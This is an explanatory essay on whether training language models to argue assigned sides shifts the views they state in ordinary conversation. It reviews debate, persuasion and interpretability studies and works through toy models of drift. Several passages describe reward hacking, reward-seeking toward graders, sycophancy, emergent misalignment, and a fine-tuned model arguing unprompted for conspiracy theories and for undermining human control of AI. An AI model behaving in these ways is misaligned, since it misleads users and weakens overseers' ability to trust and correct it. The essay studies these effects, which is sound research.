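# Whether training a language model to argue assigned sides changes the views it later expresses

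## What assigned-side training is and what could change

Assigned-side advocacy is arguing for a position that someone else chose, whether or not the arguer accepts it. Barristers and competitive debaters do this. So do language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a user asks for the case for or against something. Some researchers and companies also use advocacy training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to make it better at arguing assigned sides. This training may also change how the model answers when nobody has assigned it a side.

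Suppose a company trains one model on several thousand debates. Each starts with a role prompt, an instruction that tells the model it is a debater and names its side. In one debate it must argue that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, and in the next that they should not. A judge picks a winner, and training makes winning speeches more likely in future. Later, a commuter asks the same model in an ordinary conversation whether congestion charges are a good idea. This conversation, with no role prompt or assigned side, is the default context, and the model's answer there is its stated view. The question is whether that answer would have been the same without the debates.

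Language models have been trained to argue assigned sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on questions about short stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The model debated copies of itself twice per question, on 1,252 questions in each of two iterations, for a total of about 5,000 debates. In one transcript about why a family is travelling through space, one copy argues that the reason is missionary work and the other that it is money. Arnesen and colleagues tracked how often the trained debater won and how often the judge found the right answer. Neither measure shows what views the model expresses outside the debates.

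The worry that arguing an assigned side changes views comes from research on people. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 competitive debaters who drew their sides at random, and found that factual beliefs and confidence moved towards the side drawn, by about 21% of the average effect in laboratory studies. This does not settle whether the same happens in models, because a debater's views can shift during fifteen minutes of preparation, while a model's weights change only when a training algorithm updates them.

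### How training changes a model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Training changes these weights, and advocacy training does so in three main ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts supplied by the developer. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make each next token of an example more probable, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a per-token update. Arnesen and colleagues began by fine-tuning their model this way on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They mixed in one ordinary instruction-following example for every two debate samples to keep the model from losing its general ability to follow instructions.

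Preference optimisation compares whole responses. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the algorithm lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $g(y)$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of response $y$, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant that also accounts for the judge's confidence. Both speeches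 in each of their pairs defend the same side of the same question. This matters for drift because the comparison rewards a better argument for the missionary answer over a worse one, without directly rewarding the missionary answer over the money answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a judge or scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a simple version with Claude 2. The model wrote one argument for answer A and one for answer B, and a judge model read both. The reward for the A argument was the judge's raw score for A minus its raw score for B, and the reward for the B argument was the negative of that number. Each question therefore produced a reward and an equal penalty, and both updated the same weights.

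Any of these methods can train all of a model's weights or only a small added set, called an adapter. In the common low-rank design, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Arnesen and colleagues used adapters of rank 128, which for a square matrix with 4,096 rows means training about 1 million numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Adapters can also be removed, so a company that loads its debate adapter only for debates leaves the commuter's model unchanged. Drift is a concern only when the same weights are used for both purposes.

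### Why an essay in the conversation is different

Text in a conversation can also change a model's answers, sometimes by a lot, and this is easy to confuse with the effect of training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the effect as $p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$, where $p$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, first with no preceding text and then after accumulated text $c$. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety queries had shifted by 54.7%. The weights stay the same, so removing $c$ restores the original probabilities. Advocacy training instead changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and its effect is written with no preceding text as $p_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, \varnothing)$.

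The closest imitation of the human experiments belongs on the conversation side of this line. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin in the same conversation. The ratings followed the essay, with a gap between the two Putin groups of 3.8 standard deviations, far beyond anything in the human literature. The gap grew when the prompt offered GPT-4o a nominal choice of essay, which Lehr and colleagues read as an analogue of human cognitive consistency. A commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the slant of an essay moves GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the objection and offered new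 data. For the commuter the quarrel matters little. Whichever side is right, a fresh conversation contains no essay, and the weights never moved. (Memory features that paste old text into new conversations blur this a little, but what they carry over is still text, and a user can delete it.)

Training changes a model's weights, and that change is present at the start of every conversation. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models still chose the belief they had learned in fine-tuning more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. Their behaviour on unrelated tasks also changed. Models trained on the belief that they were worthless stated a need of their own less often than models trained on the belief that they were worthy. However, a change to the weights may not always affect behaviour, because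 weights can store a habit that only a role prompt triggers. The main question for the experiments is whether advocacy training produces that kind of habit or a more general one.

### Who chooses the side

Researchers study debate training mainly as a way for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model. Two copies of the model argue for opposite answers, which the experimenter assigns. Because every question has an advocate on each side, the model argues each side equally often. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge without an opponent, and Arnesen and colleagues assigned it the correct answer half the time.

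Models can also debate without assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use one set of weights as both a solver, which answers a maths problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution before a weaker AI judge. The solver chooses its own answer. But in one of the two prompts they tried, they told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution whether or not the solution was correct, which is close to assigning it a side.

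Persuasion training trains a model to change a reader's views. The assigned side may come from the training text, when a model learns from essays whose writers had already picked their positions, or from the reader, when the prompt assigns a position the reader currently rejects. The method does not require balance between sides. A firm that trains a model to recommend its own product uses one-sided assignment, where the model always argues the same side of a question. Under one-sided assignment, the obvious direction for any drift in the model's views is toward the assigned side.

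When a model is trained to state the strongest case for a view, the user names the view, and a good response states it fairly and forcefully. There is no opponent, and nobody has to change their mind. Current models already do this almost perfectly. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions and then, in fresh conversations, asked each model for the best good-faith argument for each side. AI judges scored the essays from −4 to +4, with positive scores for essays that favored the side the model had picked. Half the difference between the two essays' scores on a question measures the effect of the request, and their average measures the effect of the model's own side. The request's effect was 3.87 out of a possible 4, and the effect of the model's own side was roughly zero.

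When a user with a stated leaning asked the same six models for advice on public policy, three agreed with the user, one argued for its own view, and two mostly declined to give a verdict. Skill at arguing either side is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will answer when it isn't assigned a side.

### Four things that could change

The most obvious thing that could change is the position a model states. This can shift even after training on an unrelated topic. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to prefer certain sports teams supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The predicted drift towards the politics of each team's region did not occur.

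Training can also make a model's answers less balanced or more confident without changing its position. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, was fine-tuned on harmless persuasive text and then often took a definite stance for or against a claim and argued for it. Someone who used to get three considerations on each side would notice this change even if the model still leaned the same way.

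Unprompted advocacy is another separate behavior, in which the model presses a position on a user when no one asked it to persuade. On a benchmark that measures this, the same Qwen model's score rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy topics. On controversial claims it barely changed, from 78% to 77%, possibly because the original model already advocated unprompted most of the time.

Finally, training may damage the ability to tell true claims from false ones. As a comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver only to satisfy the judge, with no critic. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell. Solving maths problems is only a stand-in for judging claims, but the result shows that a model can become more convincing to a judge while becoming less accurate in the same run, without changing its opinion on a contested topic.

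### Measuring drift

Drift is a change in stated views beyond what any comparable training would have caused. For a question $q$, let $s(q)$ be the model's average answer in the default context, on a scale from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully for). Then

$$\text{drift}(q) = \left[s_{\text{adv}}^{\text{after}}(q) - s_{\text{adv}}^{\text{before}}(q)\right] - \left[s_{\text{ctl}}^{\text{after}}(q) - s_{\text{ctl}}^{\text{before}}(q)\right]$$

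where "adv" is the model that went through advocacy training and "ctl" is a control: the same starting model after the same amount of training on neutral text. If support for congestion charges rises from 50 to 64 in the debate model and from 50 to 59 in the control, the drift is 5 points, not 14.

The sports result shows why the control is needed and where it may fall short. *Generalization to Political Beliefs* suggests that its models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. Neutral text would not teach that, so the formula would count it as drift. A second control, trained on opinionated text about an irrelevant subject, would help separate learning to express opinions from drift.

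Under one-sided assignment, a researcher can test whether the model's answers moved towards the side it argued. Balanced assignment has no such side, and shifts in opposite directions on different questions can average to zero, so the results for each question matter more than the mean.

All this assumes that the model had a stable view to begin with, which is often false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about 300 subjective scenarios, five times each, and then again with the wording changed. They dropped every scenario on which any model changed its answer when the question was reworded, which left only 145.

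### Stated views and represented beliefs

A stated view is an answer, which a model can give for many reasons. Its represented belief is what internal measurements suggest it treats as true, whatever it says. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe. They record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) as it reads statements they know to be true or false, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. They then apply the classifier to new statements.

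The two measures can disagree in either direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The model took on the character in 98% of identity tests. Yet falsehoods that the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's luminiferous ether, moved only 0.05 on a probe scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. These tests show that playing a role can leave the model's internal representation of truth almost unchanged. They don't show what the model would answer out of role, because the persona prompt stayed on. Fine-tuning can also have larger internal effects. In models with emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning), falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28.

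Pradhan and colleagues found the opposite, a side that a probe could detect but the model's answers did not show. On public policy, Ministral 14B's answers followed the user's stated leaning almost perfectly, but a probe recovered the side Ministral itself picked with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Pushing the activations against the model's own side reversed replies to hypothetical questions in two of the three models whose internals they could access, but hardly changed essays written for an assigned side.

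It is still uncertain what such probes measure. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Pradhan and colleagues define a model's "position" as the option it picks when forced to choose, and make no claim about what it believes. Debate training could change either a model's answer to the commuter or its probe readings without changing the other.

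## Theoretical reasons to expect drift or its absence

Training a model on debates neither rewards nor penalises changes in what it says outside them, such as its answer to a commuter who asks about congestion charges. Any drift in those answers would therefore be a side effect. There is one theoretical reason to expect a large effect and another to expect almost none.

### The same weights serve every role

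The case for drift is that a model has no separate set of weights for debating. Suppose it wins a debate in which it argued that congestion charges fall hardest on shift workers. Training then adjusts its weights to make that speech more likely, and many of the same weights will help produce its answer when a commuter later asks about the charges.

For a single layer of the network, the side effect has a simple formula. The layer multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. One step of gradient descent (the standard training algorithm, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error) on a debate changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g\, h_{\text{debate}}^{\top}$, where $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ is the step size. When the commuter's question later produces activations $h_{\text{chat}}$, the layer's output has changed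 by

$$-\eta\, g\,\left(h_{\text{debate}} \cdot h_{\text{chat}}\right)$$

The bracket is a dot product, which measures how much the two lists of activations overlap. If they don't overlap at all, training on the debate doesn't change this layer's response to the commuter. But a debate and a question that are both about congestion charges share most of the relevant facts, so some overlap is very likely.

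Developers also want a debater's training to carry over to new stories, because a model that could argue only about the stories in its training set would be of little use. Drift would come from the same process, if the training also carried over from debates to ordinary conversation.

Ordinary advocacy training has no mechanism for keeping what a model learns separate from the rest of its weights, although such a mechanism can be built for some kinds of learning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, built one for models that cheat at their training tasks. Whenever a monitor detected cheating, their method sent the resulting update to a designated set of weights, which they deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion could prevent cheating, even of kinds the monitor had missed, and the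 models still learned the task.

### The role prompt already accounts for the speech

The case against drift is that gradient descent only corrects errors, and there may be little error to correct. A chat model has learned to follow instructions before its first debate. When prompted to argue against congestion charges, it already gives a high probability to text that does so, and it doesn't need a lower opinion of the charges to produce that text. Pradhan and colleagues found that current models can already argue whichever side a user requests. Such a model still has to learn how to argue better, for instance which quotation to use or how to answer a rebuttal.

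This argument assumes that training strengthens the habit of following the role without changing the model's own view, but the reward does not guarantee that. A model could produce the same winning speech because its prompt told it to oppose the charges or because it has become disposed to oppose them, and a judge who reads only the speech would give both the same score.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, addresses this situation with a small simulation. The simulated model chooses among several options, and training changes the score $\theta_i$ of option $i$ at the rate

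$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. If two options earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the bigger push, becomes more common still, and so gets an even bigger push next time. By this logic, a model that starts out arguing nine times in ten because of its instructions should end up doing so even more reliably. That favours the case against drift, since instruction-following is what developers have already drilled into chat models.

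Geodesic also simulated two motives that lead to identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two behaved indistinguishably throughout training, then differently outside it. Similarly, drift in a debater's views might not show up in its win rate. Chance also affected the results. When Geodesic estimated each update from a small random sample, as real training does, runs that started with the same even mixture ended with different ones. Geodesic offers these simulations as aids to intuition and says they do not prove that the same thing happens in language models.

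A similar argument lies behind inoculation prompting, in which training includes an instruction to show an unwanted trait so that the model shows it less when the instruction is absent. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), the instruction accounts for the behaviour, so training does not reinforce the motive that would otherwise have produced it. Puria also warns that training may instead strengthen the bad motive and tie it to features of the setting.

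A model trained to debate might acquire a real disposition to oppose congestion charges that appears only in conversations that resemble a debate. A commuter who asks politely about the charges might first get the answer the model gave before debate training, then a one-sided case against them after pushing back. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) offers a term that fits this possibility, defining a "cognitive pattern" as a computation that particular contexts can switch on.

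### A worked example

A small model can put both arguments into one formula. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not evidence about any real system. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model agrees with congestion charges, which convert to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let

$$z = b + k \cdot w \cdot s$$

Here $b$ is the model's own view. The assigned side $s$ is $+1$ when the prompt tells the model to argue for the charges, $-1$ when it tells the model to argue against them, and $0$ when there is no role. The number $w$ is how strongly the model has learned to respond to a role, and $k$ is how strong a cue the role prompt gives. In the commuter's conversation, $s = 0$, so only $b$ matters.

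The model starts at $b = 1$, which is 73% agreement, and at $w = 0$, so at first it ignores its role entirely.

**One-sided assignment.** Suppose the company trains the model only to argue against the charges. The log loss for a model that should disagree is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p$. Because $z = b - kw$ on this side, the slope is $p$ with respect to $b$ and $-kp$ with respect to $w$. Each small step therefore lowers $b$ by $\eta p$ and raises $w$ by $\eta k p$, so $w$ always rises $k$ times as far as $b$ falls. Once $b$ has fallen by $d$,

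$$z = (1 - d) - k(kd) = 1 - (1+k^2)\,d$$

Training stops when $z = -3$, where the model in its role agrees only about 5% of the time. That requires $d = 4/(1+k^2)$.

With a weak cue, $k = 1$, this gives $d = 2$ and $b = -1$. For the commuter, the model's chance of agreeing is now 27%. With a strong cue, $k = 3$, it gives $d = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, and the chance of agreeing is 65%. The default answer moves $1/(1+k^2)$ as far as the answer in the role, which is half as far with the weak cue and a tenth as far with the strong one.

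Now the company trains the model equally often on each side, with $k = 1$. At the start, the model agrees 73% of the time whatever its role. Its error is 0.27 when it should agree and 0.73 when it should disagree, so the "against" debates lower $b$ more than the "for" debates raise it, and the model's original view weakens.

To find out how far, write $z_+ = b + w$ for the "for" side and $z_- = b - w$ for the "against" side, with agreement probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$. One step on each side changes $b$ by $\eta[(1-p_+) - p_-]$ and $w$ by $\eta[(1-p_+) + p_-]$. Adding and subtracting these shows that $z_+$ rises by $2\eta(1-p_+)$ and $z_-$ falls by $2\eta p_-$, so each side can be solved alone. For very small steps, with $t$ as the total amount of training, the solutions are

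$$z_+ + e^{z_+} = 1 + e + 2t, \qquad -z_- + e^{-z_-} = -1 + e^{-1} + 2t$$

The "against" side reaches $-3$ when $2t = 3 + e^3 + 1 - e^{-1} \approx 23.72$. Substituting this into the equation for the "for" side gives $z_+ + e^{z_+} \approx 27.44$, so $z_+ \approx 3.19$. The model's own view is the average of the two sides, $b = (3.19 - 3)/2 \approx 0.09$, or 52% agreement. With $k = 3$ the two sides affect each other and the equations must be solved numerically, which gives $b \approx 0.75$.

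| Training | Role cue | Final $b$ | Agreement in the default context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 73% |
| Against only | $k = 1$ | −1 | 27% |
| Against only | $k = 3$ | 0.6 | 65% |
| Balanced | $k = 1$ | 0.09 | 52% |
| Balanced | $k = 3$ | 0.75 | 68% |

In the example, one-sided assignment can reverse a view, while balanced assignment weakens it towards indifference. Balanced assignment never pushes $b$ past zero, because whichever side the model disfavours produces the larger errors. If the model began with well-founded confidence in something true, balanced debates would weaken that confidence too.

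For a given amount of training, a strong role cue limits the drift, but further training would increase it. If the company continued one-sided debates at $k = 3$, $b$ would cross zero when $z$ reached $-9$, where the model in its role would agree about once in 8,000 answers. Training slows long before that because the error driving it is almost zero.

The starting point matters as much as the cue. A model that already follows roles well might begin at $w = 4$ instead of $w = 0$. Even with the weak cue, its log-odds when arguing against the charges would be $1 - 4 = -3$. This already meets the target, so training doesn't change its view. Current chat models are probably closer to this case, so the 27% and 52% figures seem pessimistic.

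### What the example leaves out

Models trained to debate write speeches instead of choosing between "agree" and "disagree". When training compares two speeches for the same side, as Arnesen and colleagues' preference training did, the direct pull on $b$ would be weaker than in the example. If any of the ordinary instruction-following examples in their fine-tuning touched on the model's opinions, those would act like training at $s = 0$ and help keep $b$ from changing. But the example could also understate drift. It has only one question and two trainable numbers, so it can't represent a debate about congestion charges changing the model's view of fuel taxes.

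The most serious omission is any habit that both sides share. If judges tend to prefer speeches that overstate their case, a speech for congestion charges wins by leaving out the awkward evidence, and so does a speech against them. The two speeches push $b$ in opposite directions, but both increase the tendency to overstate, so even a perfect balance of sides does not cancel it. The commuter could then get an answer that leans the same way as before training, but with more certainty and fewer caveats.

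Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, supply the mathematics for habits like this, which they borrow from evolutionary biology. Let $T$ be the average level of some trait in a model's responses, $\tau$ the amount of the trait in a particular response, and $\omega$ the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. For any trait that a reader can score from the text alone,

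$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, \tau)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average trait in a population. Suppose half of all speeches contain overstatement, and one training step makes those speeches 1.1 times as likely on average and the rest 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.05$, so the share of speeches with overstatement rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the judge doesn't value overstatement, as long as overstated speeches tend to have something else the judge likes, such as a clear structure.

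Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that was not part of the reward increased when it tended to occur in high-quality responses and decreased when it tended to occur in poor ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the prompt included an answer someone had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 updates, the equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to agree with wrong suggestions.

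The equation is limited as a guide to drift because it holds only for the set of prompts a researcher measures. Applying it to the commuter requires first finding out how debate training changes the probabilities of answers in ordinary conversation. The equation can explain why overstatement spreads among debate speeches, but whether the habit carries over to ordinary conversation still depends on how much the two settings overlap inside the network.

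### Which habits reinforcement learning favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The paper's main example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and produces it.

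An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety might have this effect. In each environment, the simulated model can succeed through a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about the grader. Practice at reasoning about the grader carries over between environments, so as their number grows, this strategy can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The result depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* calls strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help the model do the same task by reasoning about the grader.

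A debater might train on thousands of topics and earn reward by convincing a judge. Opposing congestion charges helps it on only one topic, and under balanced assignment in only half the debates on that topic. Writing whatever the judge finds convincing helps on every topic and on both sides. If the prediction is right, broad and balanced debate training should mostly spread habits of persuasion and change individual opinions much less. In one-sided training on a narrow subject, however, the slant itself is a strategy that earns reward in every episode, as when a firm trains a model always to recommend the firm's own product.

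A habit of persuasion does less harm if the judge in training checks every quotation against its source, which rewards accurate quotation, than if the judge is impressed by confidence, which rewards bluster. After training, the nearest substitute for the judge is the user. A model with a general habit of winning over its reader might therefore praise congestion charges to a cyclist and criticise them to a van driver, while the average view it expresses across users stays the same.

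Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. It used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be correct. Neither study involved debate, where a model can succeed only by pleasing the grader.

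## Experiments that fine-tune models on persuasive text

Supervised fine-tuning on arguments for assigned positions is the simplest kind of advocacy training, and researchers have tried it in at least three experiments. One experiment tested whether the model became pushier when nobody had asked it to persuade. None measured the model's opinions, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the training changes the views a model later expresses.

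### Arguing either side on request

A few years ago, small chat models often failed to argue the side a user asked for. In an example from *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a user asked Vicuna 7B, an open model, for a case against mandatory organ donation and mentioned religious concerns. Vicuna argued instead that donation was good.

Their remedy, DEBATUNE, used debates as training material. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argued opposite sides of a topic for two rounds, and one copy then wrote a final statement that drew on the whole exchange. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reproduce these statements from prompts that always stated the topic, the side and a one-sentence argument to develop. The 3,780 statements covered 630 topics with three arguments for each of two sides, so the assigned sides were balanced.

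Li and colleagues tested the trained model on 80 other topics. GPT-4, which was not told which side the prompt had requested, estimated how much of each response supported the topic and how much opposed it. The trained model argued the assigned side 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Vicuna. Vicuna did better when arguing in favour (90.0%) than against (79.6%), while the trained model's scores were closer together, at 95.8% and 97.9%. The researchers hoped the training would remove the original model's bias, but the smaller gap shows only that the model had become about equally reliable at arguing either side. It could follow both instructions perfectly and still favour mandatory donation when a user asks for its view without assigning a side.

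Li and colleagues' only tests without an assigned side were general benchmarks, which did not measure opinions on contested issues. They ran these benchmarks after giving the same debate training to Vicuna and a similar model, WizardLM 7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Vicuna's score rose from 50.3 to 50.9 and WizardLM's from 48.0 to 49.9. So balanced training with a stated side did not visibly harm these two models' factual answers.

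Pradhan and colleagues found that the skill DEBATUNE taught has since become common. Later work also tests how a model trained on persuasive text behaves when it isn't asked to argue a side.

### Removing the request to persuade

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arguments that Anthropic had published in 2024 in a study of how well its models persuade people. Anthropic had chosen 28 policy topics on which few people have settled views, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions, and had written a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Human writers were randomly assigned a claim and defended it in about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive. Several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims. Every argument in the collection therefore defends an assigned side, and unlike slanted question-and-answer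 data, the collection covers both sides of each topic.

One of Anthropic's prompts had allowed the models to invent facts and sources. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments it had produced, out of 1,294, so that training on lies could not explain any harmful behaviour afterwards. They then turned each remaining pair into a short conversation, with the claim as the user's message and the argument as the model's reply, and left out the instructions that had assigned the sides. They trained a rank-32 adapter on these conversations for three passes. Researchers cannot vet the arguments in advance in this way when they use reinforcement learning for persuasion, which Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) investigate in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

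Their test adapts the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a benchmark that Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) built in *It's the Thought that Counts* to find out which claims a model is willing to argue for. APE has 100 claims in each of six categories. Another model plays a user who starts out disbelieving the claim, with a belief of at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. A judge model then decides whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds.

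The original benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to persuade the user "as if your life depends on it". Chang and colleagues removed that instruction and instead asked the model to consider a statement, told it that a person would give their perspective on it, and asked for a response. The table shows how often models tried to persuade the user of the statement in their first reply. The last column is for a separate model that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on stereotypically evil replies instead of persuasive arguments.

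| Type of claim | Original model | After persuasive arguments | After evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fact | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Benign opinion | 59% | 72% | 29% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% | 30% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

After persuasive training, the rate on conspiracy theories more than doubled, rising 36 percentage points, though none of the training arguments were meant to be harmful. The other increases are less certain. If each rate comes from one reply to each of 100 claims, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The rise on conspiracy theories is more than five times that, but the 13-point rise on benign opinions is about twice the standard error, and the 8-point rise on undermining human control is barely larger than it. Four replies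 in 100 on plainly harmful claims could also be due to chance. Comparing the two models claim by claim might be more sensitive, but *Emergent Persuasion* reports only the totals.

The sample replies show the shift from balanced answers to definite stances. When a simulated user says that fresh and bottled juice taste much the same, the original model calls this a thoughtful perspective and mentions the merits of both, while the trained model calls the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled". When a user objects to kidnapping and torture, the trained model agrees that they are illegal and immoral but adds that they may sometimes be necessary to protect others from greater harm.

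### A habit of arguing or a change of view

These replies could come from a model that has changed its views, but a simpler explanation is that it learned to argue for any claim it is given. In training, every user message was a claim and every reply argued for it. The test prompt also names a claim, so this habit would raise the model's score even if its views had not changed.

If the trained model argues for congestion charges when the prompt names the claim that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, its views may have drifted, or it may have learned a habit of arguing for whatever claim the prompt names. The habit is the better explanation if the model also argues against the charges when given the opposite claim. Asking whether congestion charges are a good idea, without naming a claim, would be an even closer match to a commuter's conversation with the model. Chang and colleagues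 did not run either check. They also had no control model trained on neutral text, so some of the change might have occurred because fine-tuning of any kind makes Qwen less cautious.

A habit like this would still matter to the commuter, who could get a sales pitch in reply to a passing remark. But the developer would need to restore balance to the model's answers in general, instead of correcting a particular position as they would if the model's opinion had changed.

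The missing role prompt makes the result harder to apply to debate training. The theoretical argument against drift assumes a role prompt that already explains the one-sided speech. In this experiment the prompt was only a claim, and nothing in the conversation marked the reply as a performance. This is probably close to the worst case for keeping trained advocacy from affecting the views a model expresses elsewhere. A debate-trained model, which sees its role and side stated every time, might change less in ordinary conversation. The experiment doesn't measure how much less, and it covers only one dataset, one small model and one random seed.

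### What counts as unprompted advocacy

*Emergent Persuasion* counts a reply as an attempt to persuade only if it argues for the named claim, so a model that argues fiercely against the claim gets the same score as one that stays neutral. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain why the rate of attempts on controversial claims did not change. The trained model could have become more forceful on both sides of those issues while the share of replies that favoured the claim stayed the same.

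This gap is serious for a study of drift, because a model's views can move either way. It matters less for conspiracy theories, since a model that argues a user out of one does no harm. The later version of *APE* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, makes the gap easy to fill. It lets a researcher start the simulated user at a belief of 80 or more, in which case the test looks for arguments against the claim. It also includes a neutral-discussion prompt for comparison.

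A high score isn't always a fault. The original Qwen tried to persuade users of benign facts 91% of the time, which mostly means it corrected people who were wrong. A definition that catches every use of persuasive technique would be even less useful for detecting change. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for 40 techniques in the everyday conversation of five models that had no special persuasion training. They found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of human replies to the same Reddit posts. The most common was an appeal to logic. Their list also includes encouragement, and they count it as social proof when a model tells a student with depression that millions of others have it too. Nearly every model already scores 100% on that measure, so training could not raise the score, and detecting unprompted advocacy requires a narrower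 test.

The judge adds some uncertainty. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. Kowal and colleagues also had five judge models score the same conversations. On plainly harmful claims, the share of replies that counted as attempts ranged from 56% to 65% with one simulated user and from 57% to 74% with another. A judge's general leniency should largely cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after training, but it may not if training changes the style of the replies, since some judges may mistake a confident tone for an attempt to persuade. Chang and colleagues leave human checks of the unprompted version to future work.

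### Steering the model without training it

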